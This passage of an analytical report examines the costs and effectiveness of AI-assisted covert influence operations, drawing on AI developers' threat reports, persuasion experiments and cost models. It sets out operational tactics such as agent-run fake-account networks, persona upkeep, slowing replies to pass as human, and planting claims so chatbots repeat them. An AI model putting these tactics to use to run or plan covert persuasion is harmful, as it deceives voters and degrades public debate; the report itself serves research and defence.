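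A high category does not guarantee many readers. Trolling Stone defended an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina, and most of its comments appeared under articles the operation had written itself. It still reached Category Four because a few regional news sites ran its material. Fish Food reached only Category Three, though it had far more visible readers.

Fish Food also comes close to a test of what determines reach. The operation was linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One user had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and investigators found six of them posted by different accounts. A tweet from an account with over 600,000 followers got more than 150,000 views, and one from an account with 827 followers got 57. Since the same model and prompt produced both, OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably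 mattered more than the use of AI to write the text. At $50 per thousand views, the first tweet got more than $7,500 worth of exposure and the second less than $3.

The two Chinese campaigns from June had no such accounts to use. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes both. Data Center Bandwagon used comments and comic strips to blame data centres for Americans' electricity bills, and was probably run by a private technology company working for Chinese provincial governments. Tech and Tariffs posted cartoons of President Trump and attacked American technology policy. Related accounts falsely claimed that someone had stolen ChatGPT users' data, but no genuine account with a large following repeated the claim. OpenAI's published text applies the Category One rating only to Tech and Tariffs. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported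 that the two campaigns were rated one and two, which implies Category Two for Data Center Bandwagon, but PC Gamer gave it Category One.

### A radio station in Bangui

The Central African operation had the highest rating of any in Anthropic's report. A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital, supplied talking points that favoured Russia and attacked France, and had Claude turn them into scripts, briefings, graphics and posts. Radio Lengo Songo broadcast the material daily on 98.9 FM, presenting it as the work of local journalists. Telegram channels and Central African news outlets then spread it.

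The station got its audience without AI. According to All Eyes on Wagner, whose tip led Anthropic to the account, the Russian mercenary company Wagner created and funded the station in 2017. Anthropic linked the user to Politology, Wagner's influence branch. The operators also got material onto the national broadcaster by offering places on SputnikPro, a Russian state-media training programme for foreign journalists, in exchange for airtime.

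Claude could lower what this operation spent on scriptwriters and managers, but it would not have changed the cost of the transmitter, the frequency or the long-standing audience. An operator who wanted to copy the result elsewhere could easily produce the scripts but would have difficulty acquiring a radio station.

### What early detection hides

These ratings probably understate what the operations could have achieved. A social media platform usually notices an operation once its posts are circulating, while an AI developer may see someone still planning the campaign. Anthropic says it stopped several operations before they could build an audience. It also cannot track content directly after it leaves Claude, so it has to rely on public posts and other companies' data.

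Early detection can't explain all the low ratings, however. The International Burke Institute's website dates from February 2025, and OpenAI announced its ban in August 2026. The institute's official accounts gained few subscribers in those 18 months. The Chinese "cyber special operations" had even more time and staff. Their operators claimed to have 300 people in one province alone, and some of their harassment campaigns date from 2023. OpenAI refused to help plan one campaign, against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The campaign went ahead without ChatGPT, but its YouTube videos got fewer than ten views each.

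The sample is also biased because it omits operators who use only open-weight models and includes only the cases that the two companies chose to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable ones, so the typical operation may reach even fewer people. When OpenAI first reported on covert influence operations, none had been rated above Category Two, according to The Decoder. The higher ratings in 2026 could reflect better operations or a longer search.

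### Who saw the Russian posts in 2016

The Internet Research Agency's campaign on Twitter is a useful comparison because nobody stopped it before the vote. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) combined repeated surveys of 1,496 American users with the posts that appeared in their feeds. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. A small group of users received nearly all of the Russian posts, so the typical user's feed contained none.

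The top 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposures, and the top 10% for 98%. If an operator got a million views among 100,000 people in that pattern, 1,000 people would see an average of 700 posts each, 9,000 would see about 31 each, and the remaining 90,000 would share 20,000 views, or roughly one for every four or five people. Most of the money or effort would go on showing hundreds of posts to the same 1,000 people, so a price per thousand views can make an audience look much cheaper to reach than it is.

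Users who called themselves strong Republicans saw about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did. Most of these Republicans presumably supported Donald Trump already, so the posts had little room to win their votes. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the posts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

The study was not an experiment, and it can't rule out a very small effect. A survey of 1,496 people is too small to detect a change of 0.05 percentage points, the effect that Chen and colleagues assume for a video advertisement. If the Russian posts had that effect on all 32 million Americans who may have seen one, the campaign would have persuaded 16,000 people. That estimate is probably too high, because most of those people saw very few of the posts, if any.

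The campaign had cheap distribution. By election day, 75–80% of exposures to its posts came from retweets, mainly by ordinary accounts that people had chosen to follow. These users shared the posts for free, but with people much like themselves.

### Feeds and influencers

Many operators would gain more from cheaper exposure than from free writing. If the port agency could halve the price of reaching each person, its cost per persuaded person would fall from $62.50 to $31.25. Free writing lowers that cost only to $50.

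Recommendation feeds, which show users posts from accounts they may not follow, can give a post a large audience for free. The team behind Data Center Bandwagon had studied Facebook's recommendation system, groups and hashtags, and planned to test different topics and formats while also buying advertisements. Some false stories spread this way. Decode39, an Italian news site, cites NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, as finding that four false claims about the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, had drawn 18 million views on X by April 30, 2026. Buying that many views through advertising would cost $900,000 at $50 per thousand. But NewsGuard was counting claims that had already become popular, and a fair average would include those that nobody noticed.

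As a rough guide to the odds, at most one post in 333 from the Chinese "cyber special operations" drew more than 300 shares or comments, and other fake accounts may have supplied some of the shares. If each post cost Musser's average of 44 cents to write, each post that reached that level cost at least $147. Using a model and a reviewer at 6 cents a post would cut that to about $20. Cheaper writing can thus lower the cost of exposure by letting an operator try more posts. The saving depends on platforms tolerating the extra volume, and in this case they removed, within days, almost 200 of the accounts used against Takaichi.

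Paying an influencer is more predictable. Russia secretly funded prominent right-leaning American commentators in 2024, as Jessica Brandt recalls in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A model doesn't lower influencers' fees, because they are selling their followers' attention, but it might help an operator get that attention without paying. The Data Center Bandwagon team posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States and had ChatGPT write messages urging a YouTuber, a former Chinese police officer now living in America, to talk about the country's failures. If that had worked, the operation would have reached the YouTuber's whole audience by sending a handful of messages. OpenAI described the tactic as apparently new and did not report any success.

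### Chatbots that repeat planted claims

On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared on X that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. It was probably AI-generated, and researchers linked it to Storm-1516. More than 850,000 people viewed it in a day, before X suspended the account. By the next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation to users who asked about it, according to NewsGuard. AI Overview cited sources that did not mention the subject.

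Brandt attributes this to a data void, a period when people search for a new claim that no reliable source has yet addressed. The chatbots found the accusation but no rebuttal. She doubts that Storm-1516 deliberately targeted chatbots and thinks it may have benefited by accident.

A chatbot's answer costs an operator nothing and looks more authoritative than a stranger's post. But someone who asks whether a candidate faces an accusation has probably already heard about it, so the answer makes the claim more believable to that person without adding anyone to the audience. The operator still needed the video's 850,000 views, which would have cost $42,500 at $50 per thousand. Nobody has published how many people asked a chatbot about Talarico or what they believed afterwards.

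Some operators may try to fill these gaps in advance, which researchers call "LLM grooming". *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) explains that the aim is to supply material on subjects where legitimate sources offer little. The Pravda network of pro-Russian websites is the largest suspected case. One study estimated that it published over 3.6 million articles a year across at least 150 domains (The Daily Declaration, 2025). Generating 3.6 million articles of 1,000 tokens each with GPT-6 Luna would cost about $1,800, so the cost of writing is not an obstacle.

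Tests of how often chatbots repeat propaganda have given very different results. In NewsGuard's first audit, in 2024, ten leading chatbots repeated stories linked to Storm-1516 about 32% of the time, according to Lawfare. NewsGuard later tested ten chatbots on 15 of the 207 falsehoods it had found in the Pravda network. In August 2026, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reported better results. All the chatbots pointed out the mistake when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

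Timing may explain much of the difference. Russia shelled the monastery in June, so journalists had weeks to publish the facts before NPR's article, while the Talarico video was less than a day old when the chatbots repeated it. How people ask and what counts as a failure also matter. Nilsson-Julien (July 2026) reported in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that Gemini and other chatbots were citing a banned Russian source. A chatbot can cite such a source while rejecting its claim, so a count of citations will overstate how often chatbots present the propaganda as true.

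An operator using this route therefore has an incentive to release a claim just before people need to decide, when a rebuttal may come too late. The Talarico video appeared two weeks before election day, and Storm-1516 had made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the governor of Minnesota, during the previous campaign.

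## How far better models change more minds

Once an operator has someone's attention, the cost per persuaded person depends on the persuasion effect. Since 2024, researchers have tested dozens of models on tens of thousands of people to find out what increases this effect. In most of these experiments, participants read a message or chat with a model, then rate how much they agree with a policy.

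### Single messages level off early

For *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 models write 720 short messages on ten American political issues. Each of the 25,982 participants read one message or none. The models ranged from a tiny one with 70 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) to Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, two of the best models of early 2024.

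A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. On the simplest curve, each tenfold increase in size added about 2.9 points, but the best-fitting curve flattened as models grew. The researchers extrapolated that curve and estimated that a model ten times larger than the largest in their sample would gain less than one point, and one a hundred times larger would gain 1.25 points. A model with 7 billion parameters, which can run on a good laptop, did about as well as the two leading models and as messages written by people.

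The researchers looked for features of the messages that could explain why larger models did better. Only one predicted persuasion: whether the text was legible, stayed on the issue and argued for the side it was meant to. The smallest models often failed at this, while the leading ones already had perfect scores. If that explanation is right, the ability to write a single persuasive message had levelled off by 2024, in models that anyone could download.

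### Conversations leave more room

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 issues in Britain and collected 76,977 responses. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers compared conversation with a 200-word message for two models, which were 41% and 52% more persuasive in conversation.

The table converts each improvement the study measured into a saving per persuaded person, assuming that the improvement changes neither the cost of a conversation nor how long its effect lasts. Where the study gives only a gain, the table adds it to 9.4 points, the average across all conditions.

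| Change | Effect before and after (points) | Saving per persuaded person |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing in training | 9.4 to 11.0 | 14% |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 8.6 to 11.8 | 27% |
| Reward model added to a small open-weight model | About 6 to 9 | 33% |
| Prompt asking for facts and evidence | 8.3 to 10.6 | 21% |
| Personal details about the participant | 9.4 to 9.8 | 4% |
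| Best combination of everything | 9.4 to 15.9 | 41% |

Post-training is the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from raw text. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, so post-training presumably explains the difference between them. Larger models were reliably more persuasive when the researchers had post-trained them all in the same way, but size made no clear difference among models post-trained by their developers. Grok 3 was less persuasive than the newer GPT-4o, despite its much larger estimated training run.

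The two studies' findings on model size therefore differ less than their titles suggest. In both, each extra point of persuasion required multiplying the computing power. Gains flattened in the first study when models wrote single messages, a task the leading models had already mastered.

The reward model is the improvement most relevant to covert operators because it works on a model that no developer can monitor. It is a second model that predicts how far each of at least 12 candidate replies will move someone's opinion and picks the best one at every turn. With it, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The average gain for leading models was only 0.6 points.

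Training the model took 56,283 conversations with people who reported their views before and after. Chen and colleagues put the cost of a conversation on Prolific at $2.39, so this data would cost about $135,000. If an operator otherwise pays $74 per persuaded voter and the model cuts that by a third, the operator would have to persuade about 5,500 voters to recover the cost of the data. Few operations can show that they have persuaded close to that many.

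### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

Chen and colleagues (2025) found chatbots no more persuasive than campaign videos. Three of them, Chen, Kalla and Le, then repeated the comparison with newer models and got a different result. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports their two experiments, the first run in August 2025, with 19,145 participants and seven models. The table shows how much each treatment raised the share of people who took the side it argued for.

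| Treatment | Lower college fees for undocumented immigrants | Against a $15 minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| All four chatbots | 20.3 | 13.6 |
| Campaign video | 13.5 | 5.9 (estimated) |

The immigration result is solid because the researchers randomly assigned people to a chatbot or a video within one experiment. In the minimum wage comparison, a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the video, so the researchers used the video's effect from their 2025 study. Reweighting that effect to match the new participants lowered it from 9.7 points to 5.9, which accounts for about half of the chatbots' lead on this issue.

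The new models are one possible reason for the change since 2025, and the researchers credit gains in general ability, but the chatbots' instructions and the amount they wrote also changed. The 2025 chatbots were told to build rapport and listen, and typically wrote fewer than 300 words per conversation. Those in the new experiments were asked either simply to persuade or to provide facts, and wrote 614 to 757 words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already moved opinion on the same immigration question by 20 points in the 2025 study, when chatbots had no overall lead. The average chatbot did no better on that question in the new study, so chatbots may lead now partly because the video did worse.

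In the second experiment, in November 2025, newer models argued against whatever each participant believed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved participants' views by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. Grok 4 was in both experiments, so it can serve as a baseline. On the minimum wage, Claude's lead over Grok 4 grew from 3.2 points to 6.0 with the newer Claude model, though the margins of error are wide enough for that growth to be chance. With the newer Claude model's effect on that issue at 16.7 points and Grok's at 10.7, an operator who used Claude instead of Grok would pay 36% less per persuaded person.

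Opinions about candidates moved less. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), 2,306 Americans chatted with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump about two months before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is about four times the effect of video advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. This comparison is looser than the one for immigration, because the advertisements were tested in earlier experiments with other participants. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him, according to Science in Poland. The effects were larger among about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, according to Scientific American.

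### Whether facts and personal details help

In Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments, models were more persuasive when prompted to give evidence than when prompted to use stories, moral appeals or sympathetic listening. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. Chen, Kalla and Le used the same prompt for evidence and found no overall benefit. It lowered GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0 and GPT-4.1's from 17.1 to 12.7. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 each gained about three points, though these gains could be due to chance.

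The choice of model can't be the whole explanation, since the prompt produced large gains with another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, in the British experiments. The issues may also matter, because most Americans have heard arguments about immigration and the minimum wage for years, whereas many of the 707 British issues were probably new to participants, who therefore had more to learn from facts. The prompt may also have displaced a more effective tactic. Without it, GPT-5 often urged people to take a concrete step, such as calling a representative, and Chen and colleagues found larger opinion changes in conversations with such appeals. This is only a correlation, as the model may have urged action after people had already begun to change their minds. Lin and colleagues also concluded that facts matter, but they tested this by forbidding the model to use any, which could have made it less persuasive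 for other reasons.

An operator who loses access to one model can't assume that a successful prompt will work as well on the next model. Finding out would take an experiment with a control group, which few operators seem to run.

A model's claims don't have to be true to persuade people. Prompting the newer GPT-4o to persuade with information lowered the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to invent evidence, it became no more persuasive. False claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims quickly, so an operator gains little by asking for them.

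The evidence for personalisation is weaker than its reputation suggests. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave GPT-4 participants' details and found the tailored messages no more persuasive than generic ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found a similar result and, unlike the British experiments, no clear benefit from interaction. However, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* argues that models remove the main obstacles to personalisation, which were the work of profiling people and writing to each one.

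A person's replies show the model what they think, so a file of personal details may add little. In the British experiments, three methods of personalization produced an average gain of 0.43 points. At $3.68 per conversation, that gain is worth about 17 cents, so an operator who pays more than that for a person's data loses money. Data can still help an operator choose whom to approach, but the experiments did not test this.

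### Newer models against trained debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 against skilled people, including debaters and canvassers. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants. In three of the experiments, models and people argued for the same British policies. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies and did about eight hours of paid research. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

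| Persuader | Effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 people tested beat the AI's average result. A troll-farm worker earning a few dollars an hour is probably closer in persuasive skill to the online workers than to the debaters, so a model could nearly triple the effect of each conversation.

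Much of the models' advantage came from speed. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. The slowed model made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. This supports the idea that facts persuade, but the models were told to argue from information, so the experiments don't show whether GPT-5.4 would have done better without that instruction.

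Covert operators who use a human persona may have to slow the model's replies, because few people would believe that a person could type 300 words in a second. Participants did rate the slowed model as more human. Slowing the model reduces its effect by about a third, but the effect is still about twice that of an ordinary online worker.

The results show no sign of a leap in persuasion comparable to recent gains in mathematics or programming. The average of about 13 points is close to GPT-4o's 11.8 in the earlier British experiments and below the 15.9 estimated there for the best combination of methods. However, the British experiments covered different issues, and both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 already have stronger successors.

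### How fast the effect fades

In the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, the chatbots' effect on support for immigrants fell from 0.363 points on the five-point scale to 0.206 after five weeks. The video's effect fell from 0.349 to 0.196, so the chatbots' effect was no more lasting.

| Experiment | Time until follow-up | Share of effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2025, chatbots | Five weeks | 57% |
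| Chen and colleagues, 2025, video | Five weeks | 56% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, GPT-4o | One month | 36–42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, AI | Five to ten months | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, people | Five to ten months | 5% |

Petrova (2025) reports in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* that about a third of the shift in the election experiments remained weeks later.

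In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after ten months, so 14% of it remained, though the true remainder could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points. If the effect had kept fading at the rate of those first five weeks, less than 1% would have remained. Most of the loss probably comes early, and a small remainder lasts. The AI's lead over human persuaders also shrank, from 5.6 points to 1.5.

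The cost per person still persuaded rises as the effect decays. When 57% of the effect is left, that cost is 1.8 times what it was on the first day, and when 14% is left, it is about seven times as much. The port agency's estimate of $62.50 per person assumed that 40% of the effect would last. If the decision on the lease came ten months after the campaign and only 14% lasted, the cost would be $179. If the agency could reach everyone just before the decision, the cost would be $25, which is 60% below the estimate. That is a larger saving than the 41% from the best combination of model, training and prompt. But advertising costs more just before an election, and an operator who waits cannot try again if a platform removes the accounts.

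### From a paid survey to an election

Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and were paid. They seemed interested, since those in the 2025 British experiments could leave after two turns with their full fee and stayed for seven on average. But people who dislike political conversations would not have signed up, and an operator has to reach them too.

Participants in the election study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). A covert operator would hide this, and people who don't expect persuasion may resist it less, so the experiments could underestimate a covert operation's effect. However, merely labelling a chatbot as human or AI has made little difference.

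A bigger problem is that participants heard from only one side, whereas in a real campaign both sides can use the same models. If a pro-Harris chatbot and a pro-Trump chatbot had reached equal numbers of the other candidate's likely voters, shifts of 3.9 and 2.3 points respectively would have left Harris a net gain of 1.6. An operation on an obscure subject, such as a port lease, may face no organised opposition, so its results could be closer to those of an experiment.

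Changing someone's opinion also doesn't necessarily change their vote. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the chatbots in the election study seldom changed how people planned to vote. Shifts in opinion can also be hard to interpret, because ten points on a 100-point scale may mean that one person in ten switched sides or that everyone became slightly less certain.

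Some experiments have measured actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the models and prompts that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was close to zero. The information prompt was among the best at changing opinions but raised the share who signed by 16.2 points, the least of the eight prompts. A prompt that combined all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points.

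Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An operator who wants protesters or signatures therefore can't choose a model by how much it changes attitudes, and should expect most of the additional participation to come from existing sympathisers. In the 2026 experiments comparing a model with professional canvassers, the model also raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence for each pound available to donate, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

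Experience from real campaigns suggests much smaller effects on votes. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's 2018 review of 49 field experiments, which Chen and colleagues cite, found that campaign contact has minimal persuasive effects in American general elections. The experts in the 2025 study also expected smaller effects in real life than in surveys. Their median guess was that 14% of the survey effect would remain, which would reduce the newer immigration video's effect from 13.5 points to 1.9. The lowest guess, 1%, would leave 0.1 points and the highest, 60%, about 8, before any fading over time.

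Long conversations are the main exception. Field experiments have found that canvassers can durably change political attitudes by talking to people at length on their doorsteps. A chatbot might achieve something similar, but it would be hard to find enough people willing to talk to it for 14 minutes, the typical length of a conversation in the debaters' experiment.

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that research has focused too much on a message's effect per person and too little on how many people see it. The numbers for influence operations support this. In the November 2025 experiment, the most persuasive model had 1.6 times the effect of the least persuasive, whereas one tweet from the Fish Food operation got more than 2,600 times as many views as another generated from the same prompt.

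## All the abilities in one calculation

A private conversation is a good place to compare the abilities, because its price includes both the model and the cost of attention, and its result depends on how well the model persuades. In the 2025 test on Meta by Chen and colleagues, a conversation cost $3.68, of which $3.63 paid for exposure and 5 cents for the model. With their assumed lasting effect of 5 points:

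**cost per persuaded person = ($3.63 + $0.05) ÷ 0.05 = $73.60**

### Changing one term at a time

The table shows the result of improving one term while the other two stay fixed, then the result across a wider range for the same term. All the improvements and ranges are assumptions.

| Term and base value | Improved value | Cost per persuaded person | Range for the term | Cost across the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
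| Model, 5 cents | Free | $72.60 | $0 to $1 | $73 to $93 |
| Lasting effect, 5 points | 7.5 points | $49 | 0.67 to 7.5 points | $49 to $552 |
| Exposure, $3.63 | $1.82 | $37 | $1 to $6 | $21 to $121 |

A free model saves little because the model accounts for only 1.4% of the total cost. The calculation divides the total cost by the persuasion effect, so a larger effect gets more from everything the operator pays for. Halving the exposure cost saves more than the improvement in persuasion only because it is a bigger change. Doubling the persuasion effect would lower the cost to $36.80, slightly below the $37.30 from halving the exposure cost.

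However, *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* points out that audiences differ in size far more than messages differ in persuasive power, so big changes are more realistic for exposure than for persuasiveness.

The 7.5 points reflect the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, in which the immediate effect of newer chatbots was 1.5 times that of a campaign video, rather than equal to it. Nobody has measured whether this larger effect lasts.

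The low end of that range represents a presidential race. David Rand, one of the researchers behind the 2024 election experiment, described a shift of a couple of points to Scientific American, and *AI chatbots can persuade voters* reports that a third of the effect was left after a month. That leaves 0.67 points, or 0.67 people in a hundred if each point on the 100-point scale counts as one person. The same research found double-digit shifts on a Massachusetts ballot measure. A 10-point shift that faded as fast would cost $110 per persuaded person.

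The cost range for exposure comes from campaign texts. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate had an AI assistant text more than 1.1 million undecided voters. Over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). That is about one reply for every 110 texts. In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, Vector Political, a firm that sells a similar service, reported almost the same ratio, with 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts. Assuming each text costs 1 to 5 cents, exposure costs roughly $1 to $6 per conversation.

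The Wisconsin assistant told voters what it was, so this was open campaigning and not an influence operation. Some of the replies may have been demands to stop. The candidate won easily, but there was no control group, so nobody can tell whether the texts helped.

### Paying people to do the talking

If people hold the conversations, the operator pays wages instead of 5 cents for the model. The next table assumes that each person holds six conversations an hour, with a range of four to ten, and that exposure still costs $3.63.

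| Agent's hourly wage | Labour per conversation | Total per conversation | Saved by automation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $0.50 | $4.13 | 11% | 6–16% |
| $20 | $3.33 | $6.96 | 47% | 35–57% |

The break-even threshold therefore depends on the wages the operator pays. To break even, a model has to be at least 89% as persuasive if it replaces the $3 agent, but only 53% as persuasive if it replaces the $20 agent. Below the threshold, the operator loses more in persuasion than it saves in pay.

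Current models far exceed both thresholds in experiments. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, ordinary online workers had about 36% of the models' effect. If a $3 human agent does no better than those workers, human conversation costs about $227 per persuaded person, and automation saves 68% instead of 11%. A model that has to type at human speed to protect a false identity would still save more than half. These estimates assume that the gap between people and models holds outside a paid survey.

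Better human persuaders are poor value by comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues paid the online workers £12 an hour and the professional canvassers £140, before bonuses. A 14-minute conversation therefore cost £2.80 with an online worker and about £33 with a canvasser. The canvassers cost nearly 12 times as much and had about 1.5 times the effect.

In *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, Wojtowicz (2024) offers a mathematical reason why persuasion has needed so much skilled labour. A persuader has a set of facts and must choose which ones to report so that a listener's belief in some claim rises above a given level. Checking one selection is quick, but every extra fact doubles the number of possible selections, so 20 facts allow more than a million. Wojtowicz argues that in the worst case there is no quick way to find a selection that works.

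The published proof has a gap. It assumes that if sets have no element common to all of them, no two of them overlap, which is false for {1,2}, {2,3} and {1,3}. Still, finding a good argument often seems harder than recognising one. A model that makes 37 claims in a conversation also doesn't need to choose them as carefully as a person who makes a few.

Human staff can also find their own audience, but that takes paid time. Working Families Party's *WFP Memo* (2025) reports 661,330 attempts to reach people before an earlier Wisconsin court election, and more than 25,605 conversations by phone and at the door. If the attempts were all calls and visits and took a minute each (both assumptions), it took about 26 minutes to find each person who would talk. That time costs $1.29 at $3 an hour and $8.61 at $20. At wages below about $8.40 an hour, an operator would pay less for exposure by having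 staff make calls than by buying the Meta advertisements.

### A campaign of mass posting

Wages matter much more when an operator posts in bulk. In the earlier budget for 1,000 accounts on X, each publishing 50 posts a month, a post costs about 51 cents with human staff and 7 cents with AI agents and a few supervisors.

The estimate of the cost per persuaded person assumes that a post has a lasting effect of 0.023 points on each real reader. That figure is the 5.8-point effect of a single AI-written message in a survey, multiplied by the share assumed to last (40%) and the share assumed to carry over to real life (1%).

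| Real readers per post (assumed) | Human staff | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,180 | $305 |
| 10 | $218 | $30 |
| 100 | $22 | $3 |

Automation saves 86% in every row, compared with 33% from making the effect 1.5 times as large. Free computing would save the automated network only another 3%.

Cheaper posts also need fewer readers to be worth publishing. To match a video advertisement that costs $100 per persuaded voter, a post needs about 22 real readers if human staff write it and about three if an agent does. If the advertisement costs only $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views, as Google's figures suggest, the staff's post needs 135 to 400 readers and the agent's needs 19 to 56. The 1% assumption hardly affects these thresholds, because the same discount applies to the advertisement.

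The bottom row is probably too optimistic, since a network often reaches the same few people repeatedly. The Kenyan tweets reached no real people, so producing them more cheaply would not have helped.

### An operator without staff

Agents let a lone operator, who has no wages to save, run a campaign that would otherwise be impossible. Running 100 accounts by hand at the same pace would take five full-time employees. With agents, one person could do it with about 80 hours of supervision a month and $113 for phone numbers, internet addresses and computing.

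There are similar signs that AI is making it easier to run a legitimate campaign. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat in a difficult race for Congress in West Virginia, whose team used chatbots to text voters even though he calls himself "pretty against AI". Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin assistant, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and had reached roughly 50 by the summer of 2026, according to NPR. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the American think tank AEI, argues that campaigns with little money may no longer face the same disadvantage, because cheap chatbots can copy personal contact that used to require a large staff.

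That argument leaves out the price of exposure. At $73.60 per persuaded person, a newcomer with $3,000 persuades about 41 people, and a rival with $3 million persuades about 41,000. The newcomer might have persuaded nobody before chatbots, but the rival still persuades a thousand times as many people.

Persuasion costs least for whoever already has people's attention. If exposure were free, a 5-cent conversation with a 5-point effect would cost $1 per persuaded person. The companies that run popular chatbots are close to this situation, with an estimated 121 million daily users across six of them in March 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI suppliers could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if every customer had equal access. Chen and colleagues (2026) worry about malicious actors taking control of such systems.

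### Where each ability stands

The next table gives the break-even threshold for each ability and the saving still available from further improvement. The last row shows what an operator would gain from an ability that no model has been shown to have.

| Ability | Cost term it changes | Break-even threshold | Passed by late 2026? | Remaining saving | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short posts | Production | 25% usable (range 12–51%) | Yes | About 6 cents a post, by dropping the reviewer | Fairly strong, though wages and review speed are uncertain |
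| Long articles | Production | 3–13% usable | Yes against paid writers, no against copying | About $1.56 an article, by dropping the reviewer | Fairly strong for usable text, weak for effects on real audiences |
| Other languages | Production | Good enough to publish without a translator | Yes in widely written languages, doubtful in many others | Little in major languages, up to 19 cents a word in rare ones | Moderate |
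| Keeping up a persona | Conversation labour | Under 1% of replies break character, if exposure costs the operator $7 | Probably in short chats, unknown over weeks | About $2.40 per 40-reply conversation | Weak, a few cases |
| Running accounts | Account upkeep | 9 to 19 days between problems | Probably for scheduled posts, unknown for replies | Up to 86% of the cost of a staffed network | Weak, mostly assumed staffing |
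| Persuading in conversation | Persuasion effect | 89% of a $3 agent's effect, 53% of a $20 agent's | Yes in experiments | 33% if the effect grows by half | Strong in paid surveys, weak outside them |
| Winning attention | Exposure | Under $3.63 per conversation | Not shown | 49% if the cost halves | Weak, one small test and some campaign texts |

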